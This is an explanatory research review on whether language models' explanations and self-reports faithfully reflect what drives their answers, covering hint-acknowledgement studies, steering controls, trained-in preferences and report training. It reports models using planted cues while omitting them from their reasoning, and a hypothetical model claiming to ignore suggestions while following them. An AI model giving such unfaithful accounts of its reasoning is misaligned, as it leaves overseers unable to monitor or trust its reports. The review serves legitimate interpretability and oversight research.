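*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those answers, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Much of the apparent improvement in honesty since 2025 must come from differences in the hints, the questions or the scoring, because DeepSeek-R1, an older model, scored 74.8% in the new study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. The scoring method also changes the results within the new study. The rates above come from a Claude Sonnet model that judged each response. A second scoring procedure raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 97.6% but lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%.

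Explanations written after the answer do much worse, at least in small models. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that "a domain expert" had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Across 2,116 questions, three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose that option about 22% of the time without the cue, and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it. Three of the four models in the study attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

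A model that mentioned the cue every time the cue changed its answer would still score well below 100% here, because the models would have chosen the same wrong option on many questions without the cue. But the cue accounted for roughly three quarters of the times they chose that option, and they almost never mentioned it.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, both models mentioned hints less often on a set of graduate-level science questions than on an easier general test, so harder questions don't necessarily make models more likely to mention hints. A model that gets the answer from a hint doesn't have to work it out, and can use the hint without mentioning it.

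The situation may be different when a model can't reach its answer without writing out the steps. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* (dated 2024, though it discusses work from late 2025) cites OpenAI research suggesting that larger models with longer reasoning are easier to monitor. But a model that has to write out a difficult calculation can still leave out why it relied on one source or chose one method. Even a long solution can omit part of the process, as when reasoning models recovered from inserted errors without mentioning them.

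### What an omission leaves open

If an explanation leaves out the hint, the process that wrote the explanation may have had no access to information about the hint's influence, or it may have used that information without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh points out that the text looks the same in both cases, and searches for evidence inside the network.

In one experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the activations that predicted which option the expert had named, then changed the activations along them while the model explained its answer. In the most promising model, the predictions were very accurate ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is perfect). Changing the activations along these directions also affected the explanation more than changing them along random directions with similar geometry. Many researchers would have concluded from these results, without further tests, that the explanation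 used the cue.

Eftekharizadeh then fitted new directions in the same way after scrambling the labels for which option the expert had named. These directions could not represent the cue, yet they produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The relevant quantity is the difference,

$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta_{\text{cue}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}}$$

which is at most 24% to 39% of what the first comparison seemed to show. A fourth model passed one test of this kind, but the real intervention had changed its activations by a different amount from the control. The experiments leave open whether the explanations drew on the cue.

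This is a warning for the probe and steering studies described earlier. Comparing against a random direction tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but not whether any direction fitted to the same data would.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Hints make the cause of an answer easy to find, but in ordinary use nobody knows beforehand what causes most answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for these causes. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, flags surprising behaviour, and has an AI agent edit the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour.

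For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. The function adds `min` to a random whole number below `max`, so the inputs 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently based its answer on the names instead of the arithmetic.

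An explanation passes this kind of test if it helps someone predict what an edit will do. Karvonen and colleagues count a proposed cause as real if changing it shifts the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift is no more than 15. The test shows which part of the prompt mattered, but not how the network used it. A model could correctly identify the names in the input as the cause and still describe its internal computation wrongly.

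Reading a model's activations did not help identify the causes of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that describe what the activations represent, but none improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected the two. One tool's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The tools could only read activations, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for methods that intervene on them.

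### Preferences that researchers trained in

Another way to know the true reason is to create it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. They gave each character five random weights, between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height and noise. The character prefers the option with the higher total,

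$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on feature $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the character's weight for it.

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and noise a weight of −40, and two condos differ only in these features. The first, with values of 0.9 for height and 0.5 for noise, scores 72 − 20 = 52. The second, with 0.4 and 0.1, scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models received 50 choices like this for each character but never the weights.

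The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights that each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they weighed each feature. Before any training in how to report weights, the models' reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they are informative but often far off. The models were not just guessing what people usually like, because the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 when the original models, without the preference training, answered the same questions. They also weren't inferring their preferences from their own choices, because no choices appeared in the conversations where they gave the reports.

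### Retrieving a fact or observing a decision

Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model a fact about Macbeth, such as that he likes high ceilings, and the model can state that fact without observing how it makes a decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the preference training could have produced accurate reports as a side effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also raises the possibility that the reports come from stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring.

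Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, describe a more serious version of the problem, which they call causal bypassing. Training might change the model's choices and its reports separately, so that the reports are accurate but don't depend on the process that makes the choices. Morris and Plunkett considered concept injection the only experiment that effectively ruled this out.

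A small experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily training can produce an accurate self-description. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary labels. The model then became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", though no such questions had appeared in the training. According to the paper, the model had learned to associate each prompt with its label and could use that association to answer. The task was made easier by letting the model choose only from the 50 labels.

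A model could therefore report a preference accurately in at least three ways. It may have one store of information for choosing and another for reporting, in which case the report would be accurate but not faithful. It may use a single store for both. The report would then depend on something that also drives the decision, but the model could use that store without making or observing any decision. Or the model may observe its decision process as it runs.

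### Do deciding and reporting use the same parts?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to distinguish separate stores from a shared one. They repeated the preference experiment on openly available Qwen3 models, training only a small adapter added to the fixed network. They never trained the models to report preferences.

The 32-billion-parameter model learned to make the intended choices before it learned to report on them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models also learned to make the intended choices, but their reports did not become accurate. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even tended to contradict their choices, which the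 researchers could not explain.

Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter from successive layers. In the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the information about preferences sat about five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspected that this gave the layers that turn information into words a chance to use it. To test this, they retrained a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they also trained later ones. This is good evidence that where training stores a preference affects whether the model can report it.

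For the main test, they built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained adapter contributed to deciding ($a_{\text{decide}}$) and to reporting ($a_{\text{report}}$), then compared the two lists of numbers by their cosine similarity:

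$$s = \frac{a_{\text{decide}}\cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{decide}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{report}}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were around layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but deciding depended most on layer 49.

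The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

The measure could be useful because nobody has to understand or verify the report to calculate it. But it isn't yet reliable for a single model, because the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time.

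The comparison also has a weakness. Atkinson and colleagues built all the accurate reporters on the 3,000-step version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step version, so any other difference between the two versions could have affected the similarity scores for all 32 pairs. Comparing accurate and inaccurate reporters built on the same version would separate the effect of accuracy from that of the starting version.

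The results favour a shared store over separate ones, at least for some models and preferences. They don't show that the model observes its decisions. To test whether it does, researchers could leave the stored preference unchanged, disturb a later stage of the decision so that the model picks the noisy condo, and ask for its reasons. A model that only retrieves the preference would still report that it dislikes noise.

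### Training models to give accurate reports

Training a model to report accurately usually means showing it correct reports and adjusting its parameters to make them more likely. Reports that researchers know to be correct are hard to get. But when researchers have trained preferences into a model, they already know the preference weights, so Plunkett and colleagues used the weights for 50 characters as training examples and tested the models on the other 50. They then swapped the two groups and averaged the results.

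| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, before report training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in preferences, after report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The bottom two rows are for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. The improvement therefore carried over to preferences the models already had. It is less clear whether the models became better at finding the weights or at expressing what they already knew on a scale from −100 to 100. All the tests also used the same kind of choice and form of report.

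In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues create known answers on a larger scale by training many copies of a model to have different habits, such as playing down medical problems. They then train a single adapter to make every copy describe its own habit.

A third source of correct reports is the hint test itself. Researchers ask a question with and without a cue, then train the model to predict whether removing the cue would change its answer. But the training may also change how the model answers, so that the old reports no longer describe it. In Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, a group at MIT added a penalty for such changes:

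$$L = L_{\text{report}} + \lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{original}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{current}})$$

The first term trains the reports. The second measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The penalty reduced the changes in Qwen3-8B's answers but did not eliminate them, so the correct report for the trained model sometimes differed from the correct report for the original. Training had used only the original model's correct reports. In the cases where the two differed, the trained model's reports matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. When the model was trained without the penalty, its reports matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

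Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen entirely on reports about a Llama model's behaviour, although the correct reports for the two models agreed on only 53% of examples. The accuracy of Qwen's reports fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, which would not happen if Qwen had only memorised the training reports.

In another test, researchers trained the model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, but trained it to report only on ordinary ones. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A model given the report training but not the nonsense training predicted these effects only at chance level.

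The model may answer the question again internally, once with the cue and once without, and report whether the answers differ. It could do this because the question about the cue includes the original prompt. Changing activations while the model read that prompt shifted its answers and its reports in closely related ways (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty), as we would expect if it reuses the same computation. In earlier work by Felix Binder and colleagues, models learned to predict their own outputs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a model can do this by simulating its answer, which can give it privileged access to its behaviour without any representation of its own internal states.

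### How far report training carries over

Training on one kind of hint may teach a model little about its reasons in general. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained two Qwen models on the varied behaviours their system had found. Each model had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. Both models improved on new behaviours, on conversations from a different source, and on planted hints, which were not in the training data. On the new behaviours, they did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations.

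However, the training doesn't seem to have taught the models to use private information about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on data about Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.1-8B on data about Qwen3-8B. Each model learned to predict the other as well as it learned to predict itself. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' results, because a model can simulate its own answer to a narrow question and still have no advantage in predicting a wide range of its behaviours, if another model can predict them from the text.

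Results were mixed when the models had to give a reason in their own words. The larger model became more accurate at saying that a hint had influenced it (from 59% to 68%), but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak AI systems predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This is an important failure because open explanations are the more useful kind, since they can reveal a cause that nobody thought to ask about.

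Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's report can be accurate because it follows something correlated with the state it describes, and that training on interventions reduces this problem. Suppose hints usually change a model's answers on hard questions and rarely on easy ones. The model could learn to report that the hint changed its answer whenever a question is hard. The report would often be right, but it would be based on the question's difficulty rather than the hint's effect. An intervention that changes the hint's effect while keeping the question the same would make such a report wrong.

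Li warns of a similar shortcut in training models to report which words influenced them. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can see that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the". A model can give the right report from the sentence alone, so training on such examples does not require it to use information about its own computation.

### Do better reports lead to better answers?

These experiments measure whether a model's reports become more accurate, not whether the model makes fewer mistakes. A model can accurately report that it followed a misleading hint and still give the wrong answer the hint suggested. Guo and colleagues' method discourages improvement, because the penalty keeps the model's answers close to the original ones, including the wrong ones.

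An accurate report could help a separate program correct such errors, but removing the hints beforehand would help more. Suppose misleading hints cause 100 wrong answers and the model admits the influence in 70 cases. The program could ask those 70 questions again without the hint, which would fix 42 errors if the model is right 60% of the time without it. Removing every hint before asking would give the same benefit and also cover the other 30 cases. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, predicting the effect of an edit isn't useful in itself when one can make the edit. Reports would be more valuable where nobody knows what to remove, but those cases require open explanations, and training models to give these has had mixed results.

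Belinda Li, a co-author of the MIT study, proposes a more direct connection between a model's behaviour and its description of itself. Training would link the two so that the description would have to change whenever the behaviour did, and training the model to describe itself differently would have to change its behaviour.

Li gives the example of a medical model that is too easily swayed by a user's suggested diagnosis. Developers could train it to state that it relies only on relevant symptoms and ignores such suggestions, which should make its diagnoses more independent. Li also expects the link to favour ways of processing that people can describe, making models more predictable. A model that could represent its own mechanisms might detect a likely hallucination or a false cue and, in Li's words, "correct them before producing an external response".

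Li presents this as a research proposal with unsolved problems. Guo and colleagues found that their models' reports changed when the models' behaviour did, which supports half of the proposal, but they didn't test whether changing the reports changes the behaviour. The medical model might learn to say that it ignores suggestions while still following them, which would make its reports less accurate. Preventing that would require training on what the model does as well as on what it says, and the training on behaviour might produce the whole improvement by itself.

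Consistency between a model's words and behaviour also doesn't make either correct. A model that says it always trusts the expert, and always does, is consistent even when the expert is wrong. Consistency improves accuracy only if the description sets a good standard and the model can meet it. The earlier experiments on revision suggest that a model may be unable to meet it, because models often recognised a wrong answer and then replaced it with another wrong one.

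To test the proposal, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions and correct answers. One copy would also learn accurate reports about its own behaviour, and the other would learn the same reports shuffled so that they no longer match its behaviour. If tying reports to behaviour helps, the first copy should fix more of its errors on new questions without changing more of its right answers to wrong ones. The researchers could then alter the internal signal behind the first copy's reports and see whether its advantage disappears.
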